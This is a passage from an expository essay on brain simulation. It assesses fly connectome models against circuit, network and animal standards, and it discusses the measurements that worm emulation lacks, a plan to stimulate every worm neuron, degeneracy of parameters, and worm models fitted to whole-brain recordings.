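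They chose 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, and wrote down the measure and pass mark for each before testing it. To pass, a pathway had to change the firing of its target, lose this effect when the group rewired the network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. The rewiring shuffled which cells received each connection but kept each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, and the signs and synapse counts of its outgoing ones.

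Seven pathways passed all three parts:

- Sugar drove MN9, and bitter suppressed it.
- The visual neurons LPLC2, which detect approaching objects, drove the giant fibre that triggers escape, both alone and together with similar neurons called LC4.
- DNa02 and PFL3, which steer the walking fly, drove the legs more strongly on one side.
- DNg12, a command for grooming, drove the front legs.

The seven passes are not equally strong evidence. Shiu and colleagues had chosen $w_0$ so that sugar would drive MN9, so this pass is not entirely independent, even though the diagram comes from another fly. The response was also far weaker than theirs. MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times. One likely reason is that the software found fewer synapses in this map, including about a fifth as many output synapses per cell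 in one large class of neurons as in an earlier map. A value of $w_0$ that suits one diagram may therefore be too small for another.

The criterion for steering was stronger drive to the legs on the stimulated side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The other eight pathways passed only under special conditions or failed:

| Pathway | Role in the animal | Result in the model |
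|---|---|---|
| Giant fibre to the jump muscle's motor neuron | escape take-off | no effect until the group added a stand-in for a gap junction |
| DNa01 | steering | passes only with background activity and when the left cell is driven |
| DNp09 | forward walking, sometimes freezing | passes only with background activity, and lowers leg drive where the criterion expected a rise |
| MDN | backward walking | drives some leg motor neurons, but the model cannot show a direction |
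| Sugar neurons on the legs | feeding | no effect; they supply 0.02% of MN9's input |
| LC4 alone | escape | no effect at the test rate of 40 spikes a second, but some at 80 |
| LC16 | backing away | no effect on the legs at any rate |
| LC10a | courtship | has an effect, but so does the rewired network |

For pathways that end on one identified neuron, a simple rule accounts for most of the results. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of their target's input synapses had an effect at some rate of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03% or less had none. Minnick and colleagues suggest testing the rule in living flies. The 2% boundary depends on the model's synaptic strength and threshold, so the boundary in a real fly could be quite different. The rule also may not hold everywhere, because in the worm's touch circuit a few synapses out of dozens turned out to be essential.

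### What each failure reveals

The giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump muscle, 0.5% of their input. In a living fly, gap junctions also connect these cells. Without them, the last step of the fly's fastest escape failed in the simulation. The group added one artificial connection on each side to stand in for the gap junction. The motor neuron began to respond when this connection was as strong as 104 synapses, and it followed the giant fibre spike for spike from 208.

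Steering neurons such as DNa02 act partly by shortening the strides on their own side. A network that is silent at rest has no leg activity for them to reduce, which is the same problem Shiu and colleagues had with Phantom. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input at 2 spikes a second, driving DNa02 correctly lowered the leg drive on its own side, though the effect just missed the pass mark. But the same input cut MN9's response to sugar to 0.35 spikes a second, below its own pass mark. The right background activity therefore probably has to differ between neurons.

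The APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, make 22,926 synapses onto the Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the mushroom body. In a living fly, they release GABA and keep the Kenyon cells' activity low. The software that predicts transmitters from images labelled them as releasing acetylcholine, so in the model they excited the Kenyon cells instead. Minnick and colleagues kept the error in their main results to test the diagram as it stands.

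In a living fly, 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour, but in the model 68% did. The patterns for two odours that activated entirely different receptors were also nearly the same, with 90% of the most active cells in common. Correcting the APL neurons' sign lowered the share of responding Kenyon cells only to 42%, and correcting every neuron whose transmitter was known from experiments lowered it no further. The wrong sign therefore explains only part of the excess.

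Most of it came from a loop between two groups of cells in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first enter the brain. Projection neurons, which carry these signals onwards, excite a group of local neurons, which excite the projection neurons in return. In living flies, much of this return excitation passes through gap junctions, but the model treats every chemical synapse in the loop as fully excitatory. Once activity starts in the loop, it sustains itself. After a warm-up, 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing without any smell input, but none fired if the network started silent.

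When the group reduced the local neurons' output to 15% of its original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 6%. The group had set the rule for choosing the 15% in advance, but the rule used the range found in living flies. This version of the model therefore has a fitted parameter, though only one for 105 neurons. The drop in activity shows how much one wrong class of connection can distort a network whose other connections may be fairly accurate.

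### The simulated fly and its hand-written rules

Minnick and colleagues also ran the network in a closed loop with NeuroMechFly, a physics model of the fly's body. Twenty simulated flies searched each of nine arenas for odour sources. The arenas held 32 sources in total, many of them behind walls.

| Version | Sources reached, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 18% |
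| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 | 7% |

This result looks like strong evidence that the measured wiring guides the fly, but it depends on how Minnick and colleagues connected the network to the body. Other researchers have trained such connections, and training can make a fly's body walk even when a worm's wiring diagram drives it. Minnick's group instead wrote two fixed rules by hand. One turns smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other turns the activity of motor neurons and a few other cells into leg movements.

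The direction of a turn towards an odour does not come from the network. The program calculates it from the difference in smell between the two sides of the head. The network contributes only a number that the group calls the valence, $v$. It is the firing of the mushroom-body output neurons that drive approach minus the firing of those that drive avoidance, scaled so that the unshuffled network scores about 1.4. If $v$ is positive, the program multiplies the stride of the legs on the side with the stronger smell by

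$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

where $e$ runs from −1 to 1 and represents the difference between left and right. Shorter strides on that side turn the fly towards the odour. If $v$ is negative, the legs on the other side take shorter strides and the fly turns away. The stepping pattern comes from the body model's own controller, with the leg motor neurons setting the size of the steps, and another part of the rule steers the fly away from walls.

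The group's own controls show that the network has to supply very little. In an arena with three sources, a fly without a mushroom body reached none. When the group fixed its valence at 1.44, it reached all three in every run, and a valence of 0.7 worked just as well. The rewired network reached an average of 2.55 sources with its valence fixed at 1.44. Almost any wiring would therefore probably navigate well under these rules if it produced a large positive valence.

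The contrast between 95% and 18% shows that the measured wiring carries strong activity from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output neurons, while the shuffled wiring doesn't. Those neurons fired about 154 spikes in each 50-millisecond step with the measured wiring and 7.5 with the shuffled wiring. But 75 of the 104 output neurons count towards approach, and most Kenyon cells fire whether or not there is an odour, so a high valence in this network is weak evidence of what the fly smells. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the wiring computes the turn.

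Removing 4,608 random neurons, as many as the mushroom body contains, left the fly reaching 2.55 of three sources, so the mushroom body matters specifically. This was expected, because the rule reads the mushroom body's output directly. Another control ignored the network and replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a start rotated by 30 degrees. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when the network could respond to the fly's senses. This shows that no fixed sequence of steps solves the task, but it doesn't test whether the wiring is right.

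The fairest test of the wiring in the body was to switch off all the steering rules and drive single descending neurons. The results were mixed. Driving DNa01 on either side turned the simulated fly towards that side, as in the real animal, and the rewired networks did not do this. DNa02 had no more effect than chance when driven on one side, DNp09 slowed the fly when it should have walked forward, and the giant fibre had no effect.

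The group also let the fly learn by weakening the synapses from Kenyon cells onto some of the output neurons whenever a simulated dopamine signal accompanied activity, as happens in flies that learn to avoid a smell. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour source, and afterwards none did. But dopamine without any odour had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were active anyway. The flies learned about the smell itself only in the version with the weakened local neurons, where all 20 still reached the source after dopamine alone and none did after dopamine paired with the odour.

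To get even this result, the modellers had to confine the learning to regions of the mushroom body that flies use for aversive learning, and subtract avoidance activity from approach activity. When they instead added up the activity of all the output neurons, nearly every trained fly still went to the source. Experiments in flies give good support for the subtraction, but it doesn't come from the wiring diagram.

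### How the fly models compare with the three standards

Shiu's model meets the circuit standard for feeding and, more convincingly, for antennal grooming. It predicted results that nobody had seen, and experiments in living flies then confirmed most of them. Other researchers have since used it to find neurons that regulate walking. It does not meet the network standard, because Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be right and the simulated brain is silent unless someone stimulates it.

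The visual model comes closer to the network standard than the other two. Without using any recordings, it predicts what many individual cell types do in animals not used in training. But it covers only the motion pathways, the comparisons test which stimuli a cell prefers rather than its activity from moment to moment, and none of the published tests involved switching neurons on or off.

Minnick's model is the most complete. It has a brain, a nerve cord, a body and a simple form of learning, but it meets only the circuit standard, and does so for fewer than half of the pathways the group tried. Its learned avoidance does not bring it near the animal standard, because the researchers supplied the learning rule, the dopamine signal and the steering.

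These successes are hard to compare with the anatomical model's failure in the worm's signal-propagation atlas, because the fly studies mostly tested whether a strong pathway activates its target, or which of two stimuli a cell prefers. Randi and colleagues scored their model on how well it predicted the strength of each neuron's response to every other neuron, which none of the three groups did.

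## The view that the missing measurements were never collected

The fly models mostly went wrong where modellers had to guess or leave out a value, such as the strength of a gap junction, the sign of a transmitter or how active a cell is at rest. Biologists can measure all of these in principle. Some researchers therefore think the worm has no working simulation because nobody has collected the data for it. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that "data was the limiting factor all along". The proposal's 37 authors include Eli Shlizerman, whose group built modWorm. They credit OpenWorm with starting the simulation but say it lacked experiments designed to measure the values it needed. Modellers couldn't infer these values from behaviour or from recordings of ongoing activity, because many different sets of neuronal properties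 produce the same behaviour.

### The tools came after the projects

The Asterisk essay attributes the problem to bad timing. For decades, the only way to learn how strong a synapse is, or how a membrane stores charge, was the patch clamp, in which a biologist places an electrode on a single cell. The method is very accurate, but in practice it works on only about three cells at once. In worms, biologists also have to cut through the outer layer of an immobilised animal, so they cannot use it to measure a neuron during behaviour.

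Light-based methods arrived one at a time. Biologists first put light-activated proteins into worm neurons in 2005. Between 2013 and 2015, a team at the Janelia Research Campus developed the GCaMP6 calcium indicators, which were brighter and more sensitive than earlier ones. At about the same time, light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue instead of scanning it point by point, became fast enough to follow neurons. In 2021 Yemini and his colleagues published NeuroPAL, a worm strain whose neurons carry a fixed pattern of colours. Until then, researchers could film many neurons at once but had much more trouble identifying them.

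For nearly 30 years after 1986, nobody could have collected data on the scale a simulation needs, so the long wait is weak evidence of how hard the problem is with current tools. When Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the worm were still unsolved in 2020, he was counting on methods that were only just appearing. It is also unfair to say that worm researchers simply didn't try, because a proper attempt could hardly have begun before 2015.

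The essay also states that researchers can now watch neurons throughout the worm's brain in real time. That is roughly true of the head, but not yet of the whole body.

### What the worm still lacks

Most of the gaps below come from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the microscope requirements come from Haspel and colleagues.

| Measurement | What exists | What the rest would take |
|---|---|---|
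| Electrical recordings of single neurons | BAAIWorm's makers checked their cell models against recordings from five neurons and set the other 131 by functional group | patch clamping a few cells at a time, or voltage-sensitive proteins, whose signals are still weak |
| Ion-channel properties | recordings for a small subset of channels; OpenWorm inferred others from related channels in other species | measuring how fast and how strongly each channel type responds, or estimating this from whole-brain activity |
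| Synapse properties | counts and sizes, but few delays, rise and decay times or response strengths | stimulating the sending cell while recording the receiving one |
| Recordings with identified neurons | in one large data set, about 1,000 minutes from some 60 moving worms, covering about 150 head neurons 1.7 times a second | imaging the whole body at least 10 times a second, and software that names the cells |
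| Perturbation responses | 23,433 of about 90,000 ordered pairs, all in the head | stimulating and silencing neurons throughout the body, singly and in combination |
| Gap junctions | incomplete records | a new wiring diagram from images sharp enough to show them reliably |
| Differences between worms | about ten wiring diagrams | mapping perhaps 100 worms |
| Neuropeptide signals | a map of possible routes, which no simulation uses | sensors that show peptides acting in a living worm |

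Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, which is much more than Varshney and colleagues' estimate suggested. If connection strengths vary as much, a modeller cannot safely combine values from different worms. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two strengths is 4. One worm might have strengths of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. Averaging each strength across the two worms gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the average circuit fails although both real ones work.

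Haspel and colleagues would handle variation by simulating many worms, drawing each one's values from the measured spread, and checking whether, say, 1,000 simulated worms behave like 1,000 real ones. In the example above, drawing the two strengths independently would still produce a broken circuit half the time. The modeller needs to know which values occur together, which Haspel and colleagues list among the questions that nobody can yet answer.

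In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Körding, who both signed the 2023 proposal, propose running several kinds of experiment on the same animal, then repeating this in many animals. Researchers would stimulate and record from a living worm, then preserve it and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy. This technique swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve fine detail, and it can also label particular proteins. It doesn't yet work reliably in worms because their tough outer layer keeps many of the labels out.

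### A plan to stimulate every neuron

Haspel and colleagues want to measure an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell, a rule that predicts the cell's activity from the animal's state and the recent activity of the cells that influence it, whether through synapses or peptides. A good enough rule would make many of the table's rows unnecessary, because a modeller who knows how a neuron responds to any combination of inputs can simulate the network without knowing the neuron's ion channels. Boyden and Körding want the molecular data too, partly to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules.

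Each step of the plan has several possible methods. One concrete version runs as follows:

1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-activated protein, along with a calcium indicator and the NeuroPAL colours.
2. Pump the worms through tiny channels onto a microscope, ten at a time, paralysed with a chemical.
3. Flash light over all of them. It activates only the neurons that carry the protein, on average two per worm, so nobody has to aim a laser at a chosen cell.
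4. Image the ten worms about ten times a second and use the colours to identify the neurons.
5. Expand some of the worms afterwards and map their wiring and key molecules.

About 13% of the worms would carry the protein in no neuron and would serve as controls. The group estimates that one microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year, which it considers enough to sample every pair of neurons. At those odds, though, any particular pair would be activated together in only about two worms a year.

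The group also estimated how much recording time the model would need:

$$T = c^2 K\,\Delta t_0$$

$\Delta t_0$ is the time needed to characterise a neuron with a single input, which Haspel and colleagues put at 10 seconds. $K$ is the number of parameters that describe a real neuron's response to its inputs, and $c$ is a penalty for inputs that rise and fall together. If two neurons are always active at the same time, a recording shows their joint effect on a third cell but not how much each contributes. Stimulating neurons at random breaks up these patterns, and the group thinks it would keep $c$ at 3 or below. With $c$ at 3 and $K$ at 10,000, the total is 9 × 10,000 × 10, or 900,000 seconds. They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms.

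The weak point is $K$, for which the group considers anything from 1,000 to 100,000 plausible, giving 25 to 2,500 hours. The formula also assumes that a neuron's response is a weighted sum of known functions of its inputs, which the group admits is not strictly true. In a separate test on simulated networks of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, and stimulating neurons during the recording improved them far more.

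The recordings behind Randi and colleagues' atlas total at most 75 hours, which is not small compared with the proposed 250. The atlas's main shortcoming is that it reports average responses to stimulating one neuron at a time, which cannot show how a cell combines several inputs. Even so, Creamer's model, trained on part of the atlas, predicted the rest, which is the best evidence so far that collecting such data is worthwhile.

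The plan would still leave gaps. Input-output functions measured in paralysed worms may not hold when the animal moves, and they may differ between hungry and well-fed worms. Haspel and colleagues would use existing recordings of moving worms to test and refine the model. They leave learning out of their minimum goals because recordings of a few minutes are too short to capture it. Even if the plan succeeded completely, the model could therefore meet the network standard but not the animal standard.

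### People, money and coordination

The known sums spent on worm simulation are small. OpenWorm raised $121,000 on Kickstarter. Dalrymple later wrote that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. The European Union's funding for Si elegans went to hardware, not to measuring neurons. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls the funding behind OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "comparatively limited". These figures are incomplete and probably miss the salaries of academics who modelled worms as part of other jobs.

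Haspel and colleagues have not published a budget. Schons estimates that an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars across species, mostly for development and equipment. At that rate, 250 hours would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than ten million, not including any wiring or molecular maps.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating any brain, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. Many more biologists study the worm, but their grants mostly pay for work on narrow questions, such as what one gene or one neuron does. The resulting data are scattered across laboratories in different formats.

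OpenWorm's Stephen Larson said in 2021 that no single laboratory had all the skills required, and called for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research", a reference to the Seattle institute that runs large neuroscience projects centrally. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a smaller first step, in which modellers would publish an official list of the values they need for students and laboratories to work through. They also suggest a worm emulation institute, possibly as a focused research organisation, which is designed for projects that combine many kinds of engineering. They say that the failures of the early worm projects helped to inspire this type of organisation, but in September 2025 none existed for the worm.

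Haspel and colleagues leave open whether one site or many should do the experiments. A single site can control quality more easily, but it may also introduce its own biases into all the data, and nobody could then separate them from the biology. In either case, they want to release data and code within a month.

A well-run project would therefore plausibly get much further than earlier ones, but low spending shows only that nobody has tested this. The obvious test is to look at well-funded brain simulations.

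### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with the aim of building a digital rodent brain. In 2013 its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, secured about €1 billion from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which was meant to run for a decade. Blue Brain's published models include one of 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of a rat's brain. Schons says the work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The Asterisk essay calls the goals vague and the failures "notorious", and argues that they gave brain simulation a bad name.

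A lack of measurements is only one explanation for the absence of working simulations. The first problem Stiefel and Brooks (2019) raise in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* is that attempts to simulate complete mammalian brains typically lack a clear hypothesis. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* similarly criticizes Blue Brain for having no "well-defined criterion for judging success". More data won't make a simulation informative if nobody says in advance which result would count against it.

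Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), who included a member of Blue Brain, defended large simulations as probably indispensable to neuroscience. In an article from the Bernstein Network, Einevoll describes a "biological imitation game", in which each model is a hypothesis and the one that best predicts measurements wins. He compares the simulation software to calculus, which Newton needed to check whether his law of gravitation matched the paths of the planets. This is a fair defence, but the game needs measurements to score the models against, and there were very few for a whole mammalian brain.

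The fly work suggests that hypotheses can reveal a model's errors, but correcting them takes data. Minnick and colleagues found errors in their model by testing it against pass marks they had set in advance, but only measurements in flies could supply the right values.

Stiefel and Brooks's second problem is that large simulations have too few measurements to determine their parameters. Their examples are the worm and the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, both very thoroughly studied. They say researchers still don't fully understand these systems mainly because the parameters vary and change. This is a more serious warning for the worm plan than the complaint about hypotheses, because the ganglion has about a tenth as many neurons as the worm and decades of work on it have not removed the difficulty. More measurements help only if they also record how the values differ between animals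 and change over time.

Stiefel and Brooks raise two further problems. Researchers study molecules, cells and tissues with different methods, and nobody has a general way to combine the results. Brains are also specialised for their animals' environments, so a brain simulated without its surroundings may do little that is recognisable. Haspel and colleagues partly address both problems by treating the cell as the basic unit, ignoring what happens inside it, and including a simulated body and environment.

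The best defence of the measurement view is that Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project lacked the kind of data that the worm plan would collect. The largest piece of rodent brain mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of a mouse's brain, so the modellers had to estimate most of the connections. Single-cell recordings reach only 1% to 2% of a mouse's neurons. A critic quoted in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* predicted that anyone building a brain model from the bottom up would be "forced to estimate, or just 'make up' many details".

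This defence is mostly convincing. The two projects showed that money and computing power can't replace missing measurements, which the measurement view already implies. They didn't test what would happen with the measurements. But the claim that effort is the only obstacle can hold only for small animals. With current methods, light penetrates only about 750 micrometres into living tissue, so researchers can hope to record the whole brain of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly, but not of a rat. No budget would have bought the Human Brain Project a recording of every neuron in a rodent's brain, let alone a human one.

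## Can recordings of activity supply the numbers the wiring lacks?

In their plan for the worm, Haspel and colleagues assume that enough recordings will determine everything else once the wiring is known. This is the first testable point on which the three views disagree. A network of two neurons is enough to show how recordings can fail to supply the missing values, and what kind of experiment overcomes the problem.

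### Two neurons that fit the same recording

Neuron A receives a steady stimulus of 1 and excites neuron B through a connection of weight 1.0. B feeds back onto A with a weight of 0.5, but nobody knows whether it excites or inhibits. Each neuron also has a gain, the factor by which it multiplies its total input to produce its activity. No wiring diagram gives the gains. When the pair has settled, the activities $r_A$ and $r_B$ satisfy

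$$r_A = g_A\,(1 + w\,r_B), \qquad r_B = g_B\,r_A$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gains and $w$ is either −0.5 or +0.5. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$r_A = \frac{g_A}{1 - w\,g_A\,g_B}$$

Suppose a microscope records A alone and finds an activity of 1. All three versions below fit.

| | B inhibits A | B excites A | B excites A, other gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of A | 2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
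| Gain of B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activity of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activity of B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activity of A after silencing B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

In the inhibitory version, B cancels half of the stimulus and A's gain of 2 compensates. In the middle column, B adds a quarter to the stimulus and A's low gain offsets the increase. Silencing B removes the feedback, so A's activity doubles in the inhibitory version and drops in the excitatory ones.

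Recording B as well would distinguish the first two versions, because B settles at 1 in one and 0.5 in the other. It would not distinguish the first, inhibitory version from the third, because both neurons have exactly the same activity in each. So if the gains are free, even a complete recording of this network doesn't determine the sign of the feedback. A stronger stimulus doesn't help, since it scales both activities by the same factor in every version. Silencing or stimulating B would reveal the sign.

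Passive recordings can still give some clues to the sign of the connection. If both neurons start silent and respond equally fast, A overshoots to about 1.2 in the inhibitory version before settling, and rises smoothly in the others. B's activity may also fluctuate independently, and A will then move with it or against it, depending on the sign of the connection. In practice, calcium signals are slow and worm recordings often take only two to four images a second, which blurs the overshoot. The fluctuations are ambiguous too, because an unrecorded third neuron that drives both A and B will make them rise together whatever the sign of the connection between them.

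### The same output from different settings

Different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. In the classic demonstration, from 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit, which generates a rhythm in the crustacean stomach. They varied the synapse strengths and the properties of the cells. Widely different settings gave almost indistinguishable rhythms, and the researchers suggested that real animals might differ from one another in the same way.

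Bigger networks have the same problem. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, call realistic network models of spiking neurons "necessarily underconstrained" even when built with the best available data on connections. The problem also occurs with measured wiring. Lappalainen's fly models had nearly equal errors on the task but produced three different results for the T4c cells.

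How much degeneracy a modeller finds depends partly on how strict the comparison is. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched a simulator of the fly's walking circuit for sets of neurons that could produce the rhythm alone. When they allowed a loss of 0.05 on their score, where 1 would be a complete loss, they found one set of 148 neurons, the circuit that Pugliese's group had already published. When they allowed a loss of 0.10, other sets of 148 or 149 neurons also passed. These results come from a simulator, not a fly, but they are a reason to distrust agreement that researchers judge by eye.

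Degeneracy matters only when parameter sets that fit the recordings predict different responses to a perturbation, as the three versions of the two-neuron network do. If they all predict the same response to any perturbation, a modeller can use any of them.

One example is the fly's compass, a ring-like group of neurons that tracks the direction the animal faces. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that trained networks to hold a heading in memory, some with the real wiring and others with 70% of the connections moved. Over 40 time steps, the heavily shuffled networks held the heading as well as the real ones. But the four real networks that trained successfully carried the heading as a ring of activity states, and none of the 12 shuffled controls did. A test of the output alone would not have shown that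 only networks with the real wiring had the animal's kind of solution.

### How many neurons does one have to record?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this question in artificial networks, where the right answer is known. They trained a "student" network to copy a "teacher" network that stood in for the animal. The student had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its neurons, such as the gains and the biases (constants added to each neuron's input). They adjusted these properties until the student matched a sample of the teacher's neurons, then compared the two networks' remaining neurons. Two of the teachers had real wiring, one from the circuit that drives movement in the fly larva and the other from the adult fly's compass.

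Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the prediction failed when the student network lacked the wiring. This is a much better result for the wiring than the two-neuron example would suggest, probably because each neuron in a large network receives many inputs and sends many outputs, so a wrong gain in one cell also disturbs the recorded cells. Matching only the task is not enough. The preprint version of *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that networks with the same wiring, performing the same task, often have different dynamics.

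In this theory, the minimum number of neurons an experimenter must record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the total number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that one has to mix to reproduce what all the neurons are doing. If a thousand cells all follow mixtures of two signals, the activity has two dimensions, and predicting it requires no more recorded neurons than it would for a hundred cells that follow two signals. The theory also estimates which neurons to record first.

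If the rule holds for living brains, it would greatly help anyone trying to simulate a brain too large to record completely, but there are two reasons for caution. Dimensionality is a property of the recorded activity, so it can differ between recordings of the same brain. A paralysed worm smelling three chemicals probably uses far fewer patterns of activity than a worm going about its life, and parameters that fit the first may be wrong for the second. The student also had perfect wiring and the correct equations, which no biologist has.

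The first advantage could matter a lot. In the compass pilot, changing all the weights of a trained network by 1% in the most damaging direction raised its typical error from 3.0 to 21.1 degrees. Real errors in a wiring diagram are much bigger than 1%, though they would rarely line up in the most damaging direction. Networks fitted to recordings might also be less sensitive to weight errors than the pilot's networks, which had only learned a task.

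### Worm models fitted to real recordings

The first attempt to infer the state of a whole worm from a partial recording used simulated data. *The Virtual Patch Clamp* (Warrington, Spencer and Wood, 2019) joined existing models into a simulator of all 302 neurons and the body, with 994 quantities that change over time. The method ran a thousand copies of the simulator at once, repeatedly dropping those that disagreed with the recorded signals and duplicating those that agreed. With calcium signals from 49 neurons, it recovered the voltages of the rest, including neurons with no direct connection to a recorded one. Because the same simulator had generated the signals, the model being fitted had the right equations from the start, as with the teacher and student.

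In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of 300 neurons to recordings from real worms. Yemini's group had recorded 170 identified head neurons in each of 21 immobilised animals, four times a second for five minutes, while presenting two odours and salt. The model had passive membranes, graded synapses and gap junctions, and Mi and colleagues fitted its time constants, resting voltages and synapses. Some versions could use only connections that exist in the worm, while others could connect any neuron to any other.

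The group tested the model by hiding one left-right pair of neurons during fitting and then predicting their activity, and repeated this for 107 pairs. Hiding both neurons in a pair prevents the model from predicting one by copying the other. In a second test, the group fitted the model to 15 worms and predicted activity in the other six. The figures are average correlations between predicted and measured activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

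| What the model took from the wiring diagram | Hidden neurons | Hidden worms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any connection allowed | 0.081 | 0.457 |
| Nothing; few connections encouraged | 0.008 | 0.445 |
| Only the total number of synapses | −0.033 | 0.470 |
| Which neurons connect | 0.262 | 0.463 |
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | 0.318 | 0.474 |

The wiring makes a large difference when a model predicts neurons hidden from it, but almost none when it predicts hidden worms. A model can do well on a new worm by learning how each recorded neuron usually behaves, which it can do with any wiring. Mi and colleagues found that the model with unrestricted connections scored well on some measures of fit but did badly on hidden neurons. They suggested that it had found an accurate but mechanistically incorrect account of the data. This is another case of degeneracy, this time in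 real recordings.

The best correlation, 0.32, is still low, accounting for about a tenth of a neuron's variation. The form of the synapse equation mattered as much as the wiring. When the group used a cruder equation, in which a synapse's effect doesn't depend on the receiving cell's voltage, the correlation for the version that included data on which neurons connect fell from 0.262 to 0.087. Predictions were worse for sensory neurons than for the others, which makes sense because much of their input comes from outside the animal.

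Mi's group had no perturbation data, but Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted their model to the recordings behind the signal atlas, which include perturbations. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes the model, a noisy linear system in which each neuron's next state is a weighted sum of the current states of the neurons that synapse onto it, plus random variation. For worms left out of the fitting, its predictions matched the measured responses to stimulation 92% as well as repeat measurements of those responses matched each other.

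The 92% is relative to a ceiling set by how closely repeated measurements of the same response agree. If they correlated at only 0.5, for example, a model that scored 0.46 would be at 92%. The ceiling sensibly allows for noise, but it also hides differences between worms, because a model that perfectly predicted the average animal would reach it. So the figure supports the claim that the wiring plus fitted strengths describes a typical worm's responses, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict a particular worm's.

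Allowing the model extra connections beyond the wiring diagram did not improve its predictions of the responses. This is evidence against the view that wireless (extrasynaptic) signals carried much of the measured response, since the extra connections should then have helped. Slow modulation could still be important, because the atlas could not detect it.

The premotor model that others had compared with the atlas, from Morrison and Young's *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), simulates just 15 neurons that drive forward crawling and reversals. Each has two stable states, low and high activity, and receives input from the other 14 and from 112 more neurons whose activity comes straight from recordings. Morrison and Young took the connections and the relative strengths of the gap junctions from the wiring diagram, but estimated the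 strength and sign of each synapse by linear regression on 22 recordings, then averaged the results.

Driven by recorded activity from 112 input neurons, the 15 simulated neurons switch between a forward and a reversal state at times that look much like the real worm's. The match is less impressive than it appears, because in the worm many of the input neurons receive signals back from the 15, so their recorded activity probably already reflects whether the animal is going forwards or backwards. Morrison and Young left this feedback out to keep the model tractable. They also had to leave out PVC, the neuron that Chalfie found essential to the escape from tail touch, because it doesn't appear in the recordings.

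Recordings can predict movement without wiring data. In *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, Cohen and Dunkel (2026) present a model that relates the activity of 12 neurons to the worm's posture through a few behavioural states, such as forward crawling and turning. They propose using the model to predict which activity would steer a worm along a chosen path, and testing it with light. If the worm turned as predicted, the model would be useful, but it would still not describe how one neuron affects the next.

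All these models are fitted to find a single fixed set of numbers, but there may not be one. *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity*, a post by the developers of another model fitted to worm recordings, describes shifts in how the interneurons influence one another without obvious changes in their activity. The shifts are inferred from a fitted model, so degeneracy could produce some of them. But Bargmann and Marder would also expect such shifts if modulators keep changing the circuit.

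### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Mi's group showed that a model constrained by the real wiring predicts neurons hidden from it better than a model without wiring constraints. They did not test shuffled wiring, so the improvement might come from any sensible set of constraints rather than the worm's particular diagram. Their model with few connections is partial evidence for the diagram, because it is also sparse and performs badly. Creamer's group tested shuffled wiring with the same number of connections and reported "much lower performance", but their summary applies this to overall performance and does not single out the test on hidden neurons. Morrison and Young have reported neither comparison. There is therefore decent evidence that the worm's own wiring matters to a fitted model, but there is still no published figure that can be quoted with confidence for the cleanest test,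 which compares real and shuffled wiring on hidden neurons.

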